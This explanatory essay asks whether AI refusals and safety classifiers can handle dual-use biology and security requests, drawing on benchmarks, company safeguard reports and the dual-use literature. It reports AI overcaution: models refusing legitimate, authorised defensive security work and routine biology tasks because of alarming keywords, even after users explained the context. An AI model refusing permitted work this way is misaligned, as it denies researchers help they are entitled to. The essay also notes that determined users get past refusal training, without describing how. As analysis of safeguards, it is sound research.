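# Can AI refusals work when harmful and beneficial uses need the same knowledge?

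## Dual use, refusals and the alternatives to them

Large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, contain a lot of specialist knowledge, including in biology and computer security. Some of this knowledge is dual use, meaning it can be used for both beneficial and harmful purposes. The companies that build these models try to prevent harm largely by having them refuse certain requests. Refusals work fairly well when a harmful request looks harmful, but less well when honest and dishonest users would ask for the same thing.

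*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) begins with such a request: "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?" Antibodies are proteins that the immune system uses to recognise a virus by attaching to particular features on its surface. A vaccine designer needs to know which features those are, but someone hoping to defeat the vaccine's protection could want the same information and might ask for it in exactly the same words.

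A full answer helps the vaccine researcher, but also any attacker who asks. A refusal slows the attacker but leaves the researcher without an answer that an immunology textbook might well contain. The model could ask who wants to know, but anyone can claim to work on vaccines, and Wybitul points out that adversaries can easily fabricate such context. Wybitul places requests like this one in a "grey zone", where the harm depends on who is asking and why, which the wording alone does not settle.

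Dual-use requests also arise outside virology. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or an intruder who wants to exploit them. Sometimes harmful and beneficial uses require the same laboratory work as well. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) mentions live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

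### Where the knowledge comes from, and how developers hold it back

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, the first stage of training. Over weeks or months, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text and other material through the model, and the training procedure adjusts the strengths of its internal connections (its "weights") whenever the model gets something wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field with contributions from over 100 experts, describes the result as a base model with a broad store of information. Developers don't choose the facts one at a time. If virology papers are in the training data, the model will probably be better at helping with virology, including for harmful purposes. The weights also don't contain a separate entry for viral surface proteins that an engineer could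 find and delete.

Models learn to turn down harmful requests later, through refusal training, which is part of post-training. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers, or have people rate its answers and reward it for producing the kind that people rate highly. According to OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, the company's earlier models learned to judge from the prompt how harmful a request seems, then either comply in full or refuse. OpenAI found that this can work quite well for obviously harmful prompts but struggles with dual-use ones, because the decision depends on a guess about the user's intent. Refusal training also changes when the model uses its knowledge without removing that knowledge.

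Bengio and colleagues report that determined users still get past this training at a high rate, so developers add further checks. The most important for dual-use knowledge is the safety classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those in a restricted category. Anthropic builds its biology classifier from a "constitution", a written set of rules specifying which content to flag and which to allow. Staff use these rules to produce training data, train the classifier on it, and then check that the classifier still flags harmful material.

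When the classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released to the general public in 2026, the system passes the request to the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic calls this a fallback. The user sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the reply shows which model wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so a passage that the user never typed can trigger a block.

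Developers can rewrite and retrain a classifier without changing the large model, which they cannot do with refusal training. A classifier can also check an answer after the model has begun to write it. However, it adds computation to every request. It also has to be quick, so it is usually less capable than the model it guards, and Wybitul notes that adversaries can exploit this gap.

Refusal training changes the model itself, while safety classifiers check its inputs and outputs. Both are refusal-based safeguards because they allow or block a response based on the content of the request or answer.

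### Over-refusal and under-refusal

A safeguard of this kind can make two mistakes. Over-refusal is blocking a legitimate request, and under-refusal is answering a request when the answer would help someone cause harm. Classifier developers call these mistakes false positives and false negatives.

| | The model answers | The model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate user** | Correct: the vaccine researcher gets help | Over-refusal: the vaccine researcher loses help |
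| **Malicious user** | Under-refusal: the attacker gets help | Correct: the attacker gets no help |

The question about surface proteins could fall in any of these four cells. A safeguard that works only from the text determines the column, but the row depends on a person it cannot observe.

Over-refusals and under-refusals are not equally harmful. An over-refusal wastes a few hours of someone's time or keeps a laboratory from using the best tool available, and it can happen many times a day. An under-refusal may do no damage, because the attacker could have found the answer in a library. The harm depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model's help than without it. Anthropic concluded from its own tests that Fable 5 could give significant uplift to someone developing a biological weapon, so it released the model with almost all biology queries blocked and accepted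 a high number of false positives.

Over-refusal is the easier of the two to measure. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of computer security, used 2,390 conversations from an officially sanctioned competition in defending computer systems, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 291 of them, or 12.2%. *Defensive Refusal Bias* traces much of this to vocabulary. The models refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of prompts that meant the same thing but avoided such words, and the effect persisted when the user stated that the work was authorised. Of the three models, the one built with most emphasis on safety refused 19.5% of requests, and the open-source one refused 6.6%. The lower rate doesn't show that the open-source model is better, because the sample had no malicious users and a model that answered everything would have had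 a perfect score.

In biology, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found that both kinds of mistake had a common source. Refusals depended more on the wording of a request than on the biology involved. Routine research tasks with alarming keywords were refused, while some hazards that the wording did not reveal went through. Making such a safeguard stricter would therefore not necessarily improve safety much, because it would mostly block more requests that only sound dangerous.

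The table is also too simple, because a model can partly answer a prompt. *RefusalBench* (2026), another test on biology research prompts, found that nine of 18 leading models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts while giving partial help on at least 10% of them. In these replies, the models typically acknowledged the risk explicitly but still gave substantive procedural content. A warning doesn't make the rest of an answer less useful, so a count of refusals is a poor measure of how much a malicious user would have learned.

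### Alternatives to refusing

Developers can train a model to give partial answers deliberately. OpenAI introduced a method for this, called safe-completion, with GPT-5. Training penalises answers that break the company's safety policy, with heavier penalties for worse breaches, and rewards the most helpful of the safe answers. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the electrical specifications to set off a firework. OpenAI reports that its older model o3 treated the request as innocent and supplied everything, whereas GPT-5 withheld the figures, pointed to the relevant standards and manufacturers' manuals, and offered to help draw up a list of questions for the supplier. The method focuses less on the user's probable intent and more on what the answer contains. A licensed pyrotechnician who needed the figures would still not get them.

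A more drastic option is to keep the knowledge out of the model. Developers can filter chosen material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, or they can use unlearning, which changes a trained model to remove chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. Bengio and colleagues judge that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, and that unlearning can make a model substantially safer but often does not withstand attempts to undo it. Both methods can cause collateral damage, the loss of benign knowledge along with the hazardous. For example, a model that never learned which surface features antibodies recognise can't provide that knowledge to an attacker or a vaccine researcher.

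Tiered access instead keeps the knowledge but gives different users different capabilities or levels of blocking. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The general public gets Fable, with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, and only vetted organisations get Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls computer security "inherently dual use". The company's generally available models block most computer security work, but security teams can apply for one of three tiers with looser blocking.

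Access tiers are only as good as the customer verification used to assign people to them, which checks a user's identity, affiliation or stated purpose before granting access. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity and organisation, authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. For individuals who want its more powerful security tools, OpenAI runs a government ID check and "know your customer" screening like that used by banks. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that from September 2026 these users also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey or return to the standard level of access. The passkey guards against somebody else using an approved person's account, a risk the ID check doesn't address.

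Verification has become a larger part of company policy. When OpenAI opened a more permissive security model to vetted users in April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. Such a scheme still includes refusals. The system has to recognise that a request belongs to a restricted category before credentials matter, and it refuses those requests from users who have none.

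### Whether better refusals would be enough

Anyone who relies on refusals to protect dual-use knowledge still has to ask whether safeguards that judge each request separately are bound to fail, or only have greater drawbacks than they seem to.

One simple answer is that refusals only need to improve. This has some merit, because many of the recorded mistakes are crude. A model that refuses to help with a defensive exercise because of the word "payload" has misread a request it could have understood. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues against refusing by topic and proposes that developers assess each prompt on several dimensions relevant to the balance between attack and defence. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, AI agents that could reason about the biological details of a task sometimes caught serious threats that simpler filters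 had missed, though the filters blocked so much that only a fraction of the runs got that far. Anthropic rewrote and retrained the Fable 5 classifier in August 2026, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

The other simple answer is that no improvement to classifiers can be enough because, as Wybitul argues, the request does not contain the information that separates the researcher from the attacker. On this view, developers should put their effort into finding out who is asking.

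The 85% is weaker evidence against that second answer than it seems, because the requests that Anthropic expected to release were mostly harmless everyday ones, such as questions about symptoms, lab results or school biology. After the change, Fable 5 still fell back when asked about virology, toxicology and molecular design, the fields where professional researchers work. Anthropic said that it would serve those researchers through trusted access instead. The update shows that a classifier can learn to let harmless questions through, but not that it can tell the vaccine researcher's question about surface proteins from the attacker's, and Anthropic did not claim that it could.

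But the second answer also relies on a lot of assumptions. It doesn't establish how many requests fall in the grey zone or how much harm answering one causes. It also depends on the replacement for refusals being better at distinguishing legitimate users from malicious ones, which is far from obvious. A government ID only establishes a name. OpenAI also asks for the purpose of the research on its biology form and can demand supporting documents, but applicants fill in the form themselves.

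## What it means for two uses to share one capability

How often questions like the one about surface proteins reach a safeguard depends on how much knowledge the harmful and beneficial uses share. The term "dual use" doesn't specify how much they share, because people use it in several senses.

The oldest sense of "dual use" comes from export control and concerns goods. A 2021 European Union regulation defines dual-use items, including software and technology, as those with both civil and military uses. In *Conceptualizing dual use*, Hähnel (2024) finds this definition far more precise than the popular ones, but objects that it only settles which materials count as dual use, not what they have in common.

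A US National Research Council committee applied the term to research in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), often called the Fink report. It warned that the techniques biologists use to understand life for the sake of human health could also help hostile governments and individuals create weapons. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* treats the report as a departure from earlier policies, which had mostly tried to stop the spread of materials and equipment. The treaty that bans biological weapons prohibits developing and stockpiling them but permits research for peaceful or protective purposes, so the same experiment can be allowed or forbidden depending on why somebody does it.

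Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, define the dilemma as arising when one piece of research could do harm as well as good, whether or not the harm is military. A drug supplier that released a pathogen to sell the cure would be doing harm for a civilian purpose. An army that studied how an enemy might spread a pathogen, purely to protect people, would have a military purpose and possibly a good one. Their definition suits AI models better than the export-control definition because some of the misuse that developers worry about, such as extortion by criminals, is not military.

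The researcher in Miller and Selgelid's dilemma means well, and the danger comes from "secondary users" who use the work for another purpose. A company that releases a model is in a similar position, except that the model mostly passes on what people already know. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, defines the dual-use problem in a way that covers this case: somebody faces it when a project would probably create scientific knowledge or spread it more widely, people could use that knowledge well or badly, and the risk of misuse is serious enough to make it unclear whether the project is permissible.

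Knowledge is also harder to control than goods. Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, separates research and technology from artefacts, or physical things. Forge uses "technology" to mean know-how, such as the plans and directions for making something. Australia and Saudi Arabia regulate the supply of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser of interest to bombers, but Forge sees no point in restricting the knowledge of how to make it, because that knowledge is too widely available. A government that fails to stop one sale can still stop the next, but Forge observes that knowledge of how to make a weapon is permanent once people have it.

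### Items, requests and capabilities

With AI models, it helps to distinguish dual-use items, requests and capabilities. A dual-use item is something one person can hand to another, such as a bag of fertiliser, a laboratory machine or a published paper. A dual-use request is a message that both an honest and a dishonest person might send to a model. A dual-use capability is knowledge or skill, in a person or a model, that both a harmful and a beneficial task draw on.

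A request can be dual use without causing much of a problem. Someone who asks for a spectacular chemistry demonstration could be a teacher or could want to hurt people, but a model can suggest one that would be useless as a weapon. Conversely, a request to lock up a hospital's files and demand money for them has only one plausible purpose, but it requires much the same programming skill that ordinary software developers use every day.

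Refusals apply to requests, so a model can refuse the request about the hospital without losing any programming skill. Refusing becomes difficult when a request is ambiguous and any answer good enough for an honest user would also help an attacker. This is capability-level dual use, in which the harmful and beneficial tasks rely on the same knowledge or skill, so nobody can remove one without the other.

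One test of whether two uses share a capability is whether the harmful use could be removed while leaving the beneficial one intact. UK Parliament's *The Dual-Use Dilemma* (2009), a briefing note for legislators, similarly defines dilemmas as cases where the same scientific work can do good or harm and "it is unclear how to prevent misuse without foregoing beneficial applications".

Applying the test means comparing what the two tasks require. Call everything that the harmful task requires H, and everything that the beneficial task requires B. A developer who wants to protect the beneficial use can only remove what is in H but not in B. If H lies wholly inside B, there is nothing to remove. If something is left over, removing it will stop an attacker only if the attacker can't do without it and can't easily get it elsewhere. (Whether engineers can actually cut a chosen piece of knowledge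 out of a trained model is a further problem.)

Even when two uses fail this test, it can still be possible to prevent misuse. Douglas describes "escaping" a dual-use problem by finding a new way to prevent misuse that keeps the desirable uses, and it might have nothing to do with the content of the knowledge. For example, a government could guard the dangerous materials, or a company could check who its customers are. Failing the test means only that withholding the knowledge from everyone to keep it from attackers would also prevent the beneficial use.

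### Vaccines, venom, software flaws and drug design

Live vaccines do badly on the test because their makers have to grow the pathogen. The National Research Council notes that many of the methods for developing weakened live vaccines against viral diseases can also have offensive applications. A model that couldn't help anyone grow viruses would be of little use to these manufacturers. But a weapon requires more than a supply of the pathogen. The UK Parliament's note mentions dispersal as one of many technical hurdles to producing an effective biological weapon, and a vaccine maker doesn't need to solve that problem.

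Defence against biological weapons shares much more knowledge with weapon-making than vaccine production does. Miller and Selgelid write that defenders have to understand how an agent causes disease, how it gets past the body's defences and how it might spread, and that this is also "exactly what would be required" to develop the weapon. The overlap therefore depends on the beneficial use, and a developer who wanted to serve biodefence laboratories as well as vaccine makers could withhold very little of this knowledge.

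Forge, on the other hand, doesn't regard pathogens such as smallpox and anthrax as primarily a dual-use issue, since people just need to guard and control the samples. This conflicts less with the vaccine example than it seems to, because samples are items that a laboratory can lock in a freezer. The vaccine example involves the skill of growing viruses, a capability that staff still have when they leave the laboratory.

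Captopril, the blood-pressure drug, is a weaker example than live vaccines, although the overlap is if anything greater. The venom of a Brazilian pit viper contains peptides (short chains of amino acids) that block an enzyme. *Animal Venoms Targeting Cellular Mechanisms* explains that the body needs this enzyme to make a substance that narrows the blood vessels. Blocking it lowers blood pressure, which harms the snake's prey but helps a patient with hypertension. Chemists designed captopril from the structure of two such peptides, and *Snake Venom Components as Therapeutic Drugs in Ischemic Heart Disease* credits it as the first drug to turn the toxic effect of an animal venom into a treatment.

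The same explanation covers how the snake venom lowers blood pressure and how captopril does, so nobody could delete one and keep the other. But knowing how a snakebite lowers blood pressure is not much help to anyone who wants to kill a large number of people, so captopril is an example of overlap that poses little danger.

With software flaws, the harmful and beneficial uses overlap a lot, and the danger is greater. A programmer and an intruder may do exactly the same work to find a flaw. The programmer then writes a patch, while the intruder writes an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. If an AI developer allowed patches but blocked exploits, it would hinder security teams, who also write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious or to check that a patch has worked. It also wouldn't stop an intruder who only needed help finding the flaw and could write the exploit unaided.

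Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug development company, has switched its drug-design software from a beneficial use to a harmful one. The software proposed new molecules and lowered their scores if it predicted they would be toxic. To prepare a talk for an arms-control conference in Switzerland, the company reversed this scoring so that toxicity raised a molecule's score. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the software produced 40,000 highly toxic candidates within hours. The researchers had spent decades using computers to improve human health, and they wrote that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us".

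Nobody made any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of drug design, concludes that the exercise showed how easily someone could redirect the search but did not show that the molecules were as toxic as the software predicted.

The two uses of this software are almost impossible to separate at the level of capability. A program must predict which molecules are toxic in order to avoid them, and the same prediction works just as well for finding them. Without that prediction, drug designers would lose a safety check. Requests are easier to separate, because hardly anyone has a good reason to ask for molecules that are as poisonous to people as possible. A company that ran the software on its own servers could refuse to reverse the scoring to favor toxicity, but anyone with their own copy could make the change themselves. The researchers recommended offering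 such models through a public interface, with the code and data available only on request, to give more control over how people use them.

### Where the uses come apart

Some harmful tasks have almost no legitimate counterpart. Forge doesn't count the know-how for improvising weapons as dual use, because it has no good use. In computing, the closest cases are ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment, and software for destroying other people's data on a large scale. Defenders have to recognise ransomware and study captured samples, but they seldom need a new working version, so a model that refuses to write one takes very little away from its honest users.

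Even ransomware consists largely of ordinary parts. Banks encrypt files, and companies erase old disks before throwing them away. An attacker combines these parts differently and uses them on someone else's files or disks. A model can only refuse on the basis of this difference if it is visible in the request, and an attacker who asked for the parts one at a time might hide it.

Most specialist knowledge falls somewhere between ransomware and live vaccines, and the consequences of overlap vary between fields. The UK Parliament's note discusses using lasers to enrich uranium, which can then fuel a power station or, if highly enriched, a nuclear weapon. Most of the equipment's components also have non-nuclear uses, and researchers could develop the techniques on other elements and switch to uranium only as a final step. The overlap in knowledge may be as large as in biology, but a bomb maker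 still needs uranium, which governments can guard.

The National Research Council thought it futile to try to restrict physical access to dangerous pathogens the way governments restrict access to nuclear materials, and it saw no more hope of confining biological knowledge to a few countries. Knowledge with both harmful and beneficial uses is therefore more worrying in biology than in nuclear physics, because there are fewer other obstacles to misuse.

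Overlap also depends on how detailed the knowledge is. A school-level account of how viruses infect cells is useful to many people and gives an attacker little that they couldn't find in a library. Complete instructions for a particular weapon are useful to almost nobody except an attacker. The detail a professional virologist needs falls between these two levels, and it has many good uses but could also be a real help to an attacker.

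Anthropic illustrates its biology classifier with a diagram in a similar order. Clearly benign content is at one end, followed by a safety margin of very likely benign content that the classifier blocks anyway, then dual-use content, then clearly harmful content. A single scale is convenient for setting a threshold, but it can hide the difference between how much two uses overlap and how bad the harmful one would be. The captopril example has a lot of overlap and little danger, so it isn't obvious where it belongs on such a scale.

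Forge argues that controls do more good the "higher up" they take effect on the spectrum from research to finished weapon, because a group that never gets the knowledge can't use it to threaten anyone. That may be true of the harm they prevent, but basic research also has the largest number of beneficial uses, so controls on it are likely to hinder honest researchers the most.

### The objection that everything is dual use

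If overlap is a matter of degree, almost everything has some. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist quoted by the National Research Council, listed metallurgy, explosives, internal combustion, aviation, electronics and nuclear energy, and noted that people had exploited all of them for hostile purposes. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, says that almost every technology in the biosciences can count as dual use. Hähnel warns that a list of dual-use goods based on potential risk alone could include knives or computers. On this view, calling virology "dual use" gives no reason to treat it differently from kitchen knives, which shops sell without asking buyers how they will use them.

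This seems right as a criticism of the label. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) wrote in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, a decade after the Fink report, that the concept had not served its intended purpose of clearly identifying research that might need extra scrutiny. But the objection also counts against the view that refusals are hopeless in a field just because it is dual use. Ransomware, for example, shares most of its parts with legitimate software, yet refusing to write it hinders honest users very little.

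Forge provisionally defines something as dual use only if there is a high enough risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that someone will use it in an improvised one, and only if weapons were not its main purpose originally. The mere possibility of misuse is not enough. The classification can therefore change with time and place. Forge gives the example of scissors, which are dual use from airport security until the passenger leaves baggage claim. This definition keeps the category manageable, although Forge concedes that risk and threat are difficult to estimate. Because it covers only weapons, it also leaves out much of what criminals might want from an AI model, such as help with theft.

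Journal editors have had to make this kind of judgement. A UK Parliament note from July 2009 reports that the Nature Publishing Group had received 74,000 biology submissions since 2005 and flagged 28 of them, or about one in 2,600, for further review on security grounds. It rejected or amended none of the 28. The editors were able to single out a few papers in a field where almost any paper could be called dual use. These figures don't show that they judged the papers correctly, and a sceptic could take the lack of rejections as a sign that they were too relaxed.

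The argument against refusals therefore has to depend on how much the uses overlap and how severe the harm could be. A kitchen knife works as well for murder as for cooking, but one knife can do only limited damage, so shops have little reason to turn customers away. Ransomware can do enormous damage, but a model can refuse to write it with little harm to honest users. Refusals are most difficult in areas such as professional virology, where the overlap is large and a single wrong answer could contribute to a catastrophe. The National Research Council doubted that anyone could separate legitimate from prohibited research of this kind in advance, by category or from a distance, as a safety classifier has to.

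## The argument that a refusal cannot tell users apart

The doubt about whether any classifier could sort vaccine researchers from attackers comes from a more general argument about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) made it in *AI safety is not a model property*: a model asked for help usually doesn't have the facts that would settle whether to give it. Wybitul applied the point to dual-use requests a year later and proposed supplying some of those facts by verifying users. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

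1. Some harmful tasks and some beneficial tasks need the same answer.
2. A refusal-based safeguard works only from the content of requests and answers.
3. Users can invent any context that they type.
4. So in the grey zone, the safeguard has to over-refuse, under-refuse or do some of both.
5. Better training doesn't change this, because it adds no information about the user.

A model could follow its policy perfectly and still help an attacker, if the policy allows the answer. This problem is separate from jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to break its own rules. Narayanan and Kapoor think jailbreaks are potentially fixable, and Wybitul calls resistance to them "orthogonal" to the dual-use problem.

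### Testing the premises

Phishing, an example from outside biology, shows most clearly how two tasks can need the same answer. A phishing email tricks people into opening a malicious link or attachment, but its text can be an ordinary message about a work deadline. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the malicious part is the web page or the attachment, which the model never receives. The model would therefore have to refuse to write any emails to be sure of refusing all the phishing ones.

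Narayanan and Kapoor make much the same argument about biology, saying that a model would have to refuse to assist with any bioengineering to be sure of not assisting bioterrorists. This may be true if "sure" means certain, but the phishing example doesn't support so broad a claim, because weapon-makers and honest biologists need only some of the same knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model can refuse to make them without knowing the context.

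A refusal-based safeguard works only from content, almost by definition, but a company can look at more than one message. People can request a harmful whole in harmless parts, and an account's history may show a pattern that no single request does. Narayanan and Kapoor consider reviewing accounts far easier than building safety into the model, since an account may have made hundreds of queries and analysts sometimes have an actual attack as evidence of intent. After such a review, a company can close an account but can't take back an answer, so review should work better against people who need help for months than against someone who needs one fact.

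*RefusalBench* gives some idea of how much unverified text, such as context that users type, can affect refusals. It tested four alternative versions of the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) on 36 of its biology prompts and five models, with nothing about the user verified in any version. Refusal rates for the two Anthropic models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points. For the other three, the gap between the most and least permissive version ranged from 26.7 to 86.7 points.

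Attackers can lie to a safeguard that gives weight to what users say about themselves. The steadier models avoid this problem, but a safeguard that ignores such statements also makes honest explanations useless. This is roughly what happened to the security competitors who told models that their work was authorised and were still refused. A partial solution is to give weight to context that takes expertise to fake, such as a long discussion of why an experiment failed, which is harder to invent than a job title. But this wouldn't exclude an attacker who has the expertise.

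### How far content can separate two groups

How badly a content-based safeguard has to do depends on how different the two groups' requests are, and there is a standard statistical measure of that. For each possible text x, let M(x) be the fraction of malicious requests that consist of exactly that text, and L(x) the fraction of legitimate requests that do. A safeguard blocks x with some probability r(x), anywhere from 0 to 1, and this probability can't depend on the sender. The share of malicious requests that it blocks, minus the share of legitimate requests that it blocks, is the sum over all texts of

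r(x) × (M(x) − L(x)).

The sum is largest when the safeguard always blocks the texts that are more common among malicious requests and never blocks any others. It then equals the total variation distance between the two groups, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between M(x) and L(x). The distance is 0 if both groups send the same texts in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no texts in common. No rule based on content can separate the groups by more than this distance, however intelligent the system that applies it.

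Suppose 40% of malicious requests are explicit requests for a weapon, which legitimate users never make. The other 60% are the question about viral surface proteins, which is also the only question legitimate users ask. The distance between malicious and legitimate requests is then 0.4. A safeguard can block the explicit requests without affecting any legitimate user. To also stop half of the remaining malicious requests, it has to block half of the legitimate ones.

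The distance can also shrink if attackers stop making the outright requests. They would then have to rely on answers that honest users also want. In the long run, the distance therefore depends less on how attackers phrase their requests than on whether they need anything that honest users don't.

A separate difficulty is that malicious requests are presumably rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. A rule that blocks 95% of malicious requests and 5% of legitimate ones would block 95 malicious requests and 49,995 legitimate ones, so only about one blocked request in 527 would be malicious. Yet this is a very good rule, since it is possible only if the distance between the groups is at least 0.90. The table shows how the results change if the groups are more alike and the rule must still block 95 of the 100 malicious requests.

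| Distance between the groups | Minimum share of legitimate requests blocked | Minimum number blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5% | 49,995 |
| 0.50 | 45% | 449,955 |
| 0 (identical requests) | 95% | 949,905 |

The first row has false alarms mainly because attackers are rare, and a better classifier might reduce them if the true difference between the groups is greater than 0.90. The false alarms in the last row occur because the groups overlap, so no classifier can reduce them without letting more attackers through.

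Researchers have measured this kind of separation on test prompts. *RefusalBench* uses the same subtraction, under the name Youden's J, to compare how often models refuse dual-use and benign prompts. Grok 4.20 scored highest of the 19 models, at 0.787, although it ranked seventh in how often it refused overall. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus refused dual-use prompts 55.3 percentage points more often than benign prompts for matching tasks. But on a separate set of legitimate biology questions, two Claude models refused about a third, while Google's Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none.

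These scores don't show that content can separate the groups, because the prompts differ in subject and nobody knows how the people who send them differ. One of the dual-use prompts in *RefusalBench* asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin. *BioSecBench-Refusal* contains a very similar task, designing molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, and classes it as routine because it resembles developing antivenom. A model that refused both would gain on one benchmark and lose on the other. A high J shows that a model can recognise a risky topic, which is useful, but an honest researcher may have good reason to work on that topic.

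*BioSecBench-Refusal* found almost no useful separation between routine tasks and tasks with a concealed hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. In nearly every combination, the rate was higher on the routine tasks, which is worse than refusing at random.

This result suggests that better training can improve safeguards. The hazards they missed were present in the content, in attached files of biological data. When the benchmark asked models to judge whether a task was acceptable instead of carrying it out, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when they were given the task to carry out. The gain and the sample are both small, but there is evidently room for improvement. Training can move a safeguard closer to the limit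 set by the total variation distance, but it can't raise that limit. Safe-completion can't raise it either, because a less detailed answer is still the same for both groups of users.

### When it pays to refuse everyone

A refusal can be worthwhile even if it treats everyone alike. Let p be the chance that a request is malicious, let H now stand for the harm that an answer would do in malicious hands, and let B be the benefit that a legitimate user would lose through a refusal. Answering has an expected cost of p × H, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. Refusing is therefore better when

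p × H > (1 − p) × B.

A safeguard can apply this rule without telling users apart. In the hypothetical service, where one request in 10,000 is malicious, p is 0.0001 and refusing is the better choice once H is more than 9,999 times B. If an answer is worth $10 to an honest user, the harm has to exceed $99,990.

For a pandemic, H is the cost of the pandemic multiplied by how much the answer raises the chance of one, so even a harm that large may not reach the threshold. If a pandemic would cost $1 trillion, an answer that raised the chance by one in ten million would do $100,000 of expected harm and just reach it. An answer that raised the chance by one in a billion would fall far short. People who agree about everything else could easily disagree about which of these probabilities is right.

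Narayanan and Kapoor accept this reasoning in one case. They had first listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as an exception to their argument, because a model should refuse to make them. A reader objected that a model can't determine whether the subject consented, so it would have to refuse all intimate images. They agreed, and added that many developers do this and that it is worthwhile, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify. The model can't tell honest users from others in either case, but the refusals differ in what honest users lose and what harm is prevented.

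Putting numbers into the rule is much harder. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) makes an unusually explicit attempt for one danger, that an individual or very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. The model starts with how many people could make such a virus, then estimates how many would try, how many the authorities would stop and how often an attack would spread. Righetti guesses that between 0.01 and 0.3 per million people with the ability would try in a given year.

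These rates are per person, so they can't simply replace p, which is per request. One attacker might send hundreds of requests, and most honest people never ask about virology, so the malicious share of virology requests could be well above the malicious share of the population.

Righetti's totals are more useful here because they remove the need to guess p. Righetti considers a hypothetical future system that helps an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps plan attacks. Without new protective measures, the estimated chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to 1.0% a year. That adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at roughly $100 billion. If refusals prevented a tenth of this harm, they would be worth having even if they cost honest users up to about $10 billion a year.

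The estimate is very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the higher figure runs from 0.15% to about 13% a year, and the median estimate from 11 outside reviewers was 0.6%. The calculation also covers only the harm, not how much vaccine makers and virologists would lose from refusals. Wybitul estimates that only 0.85% of queries concern pathogens, but a small number of queries can matter a lot if they come from the people who develop treatments.

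### How much help there is to withhold

All of this depends on uplift, which is how much a model helps an attacker. If uplift is small, H is small and there is little reason to refuse anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor thought in 2024 that information about creating pathogens was readily available online, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them and spreading the weapon.

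The largest laboratory trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), partly supports them. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a laboratory to work on five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. The trial therefore tested how much the models could help novices, not how well the classifiers block that help.

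Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked intermediate steps. When the tasks were pooled, its estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times that of the other group, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone.

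This doesn't prove that models give no uplift. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its results are compatible with AI raising the completion rate to as much as 2.62 times that of the internet group, or about 17%. That gain of more than 10 percentage points would be around the size of the increase in Righetti's scenario, although the trial's tasks were simpler than making influenza. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

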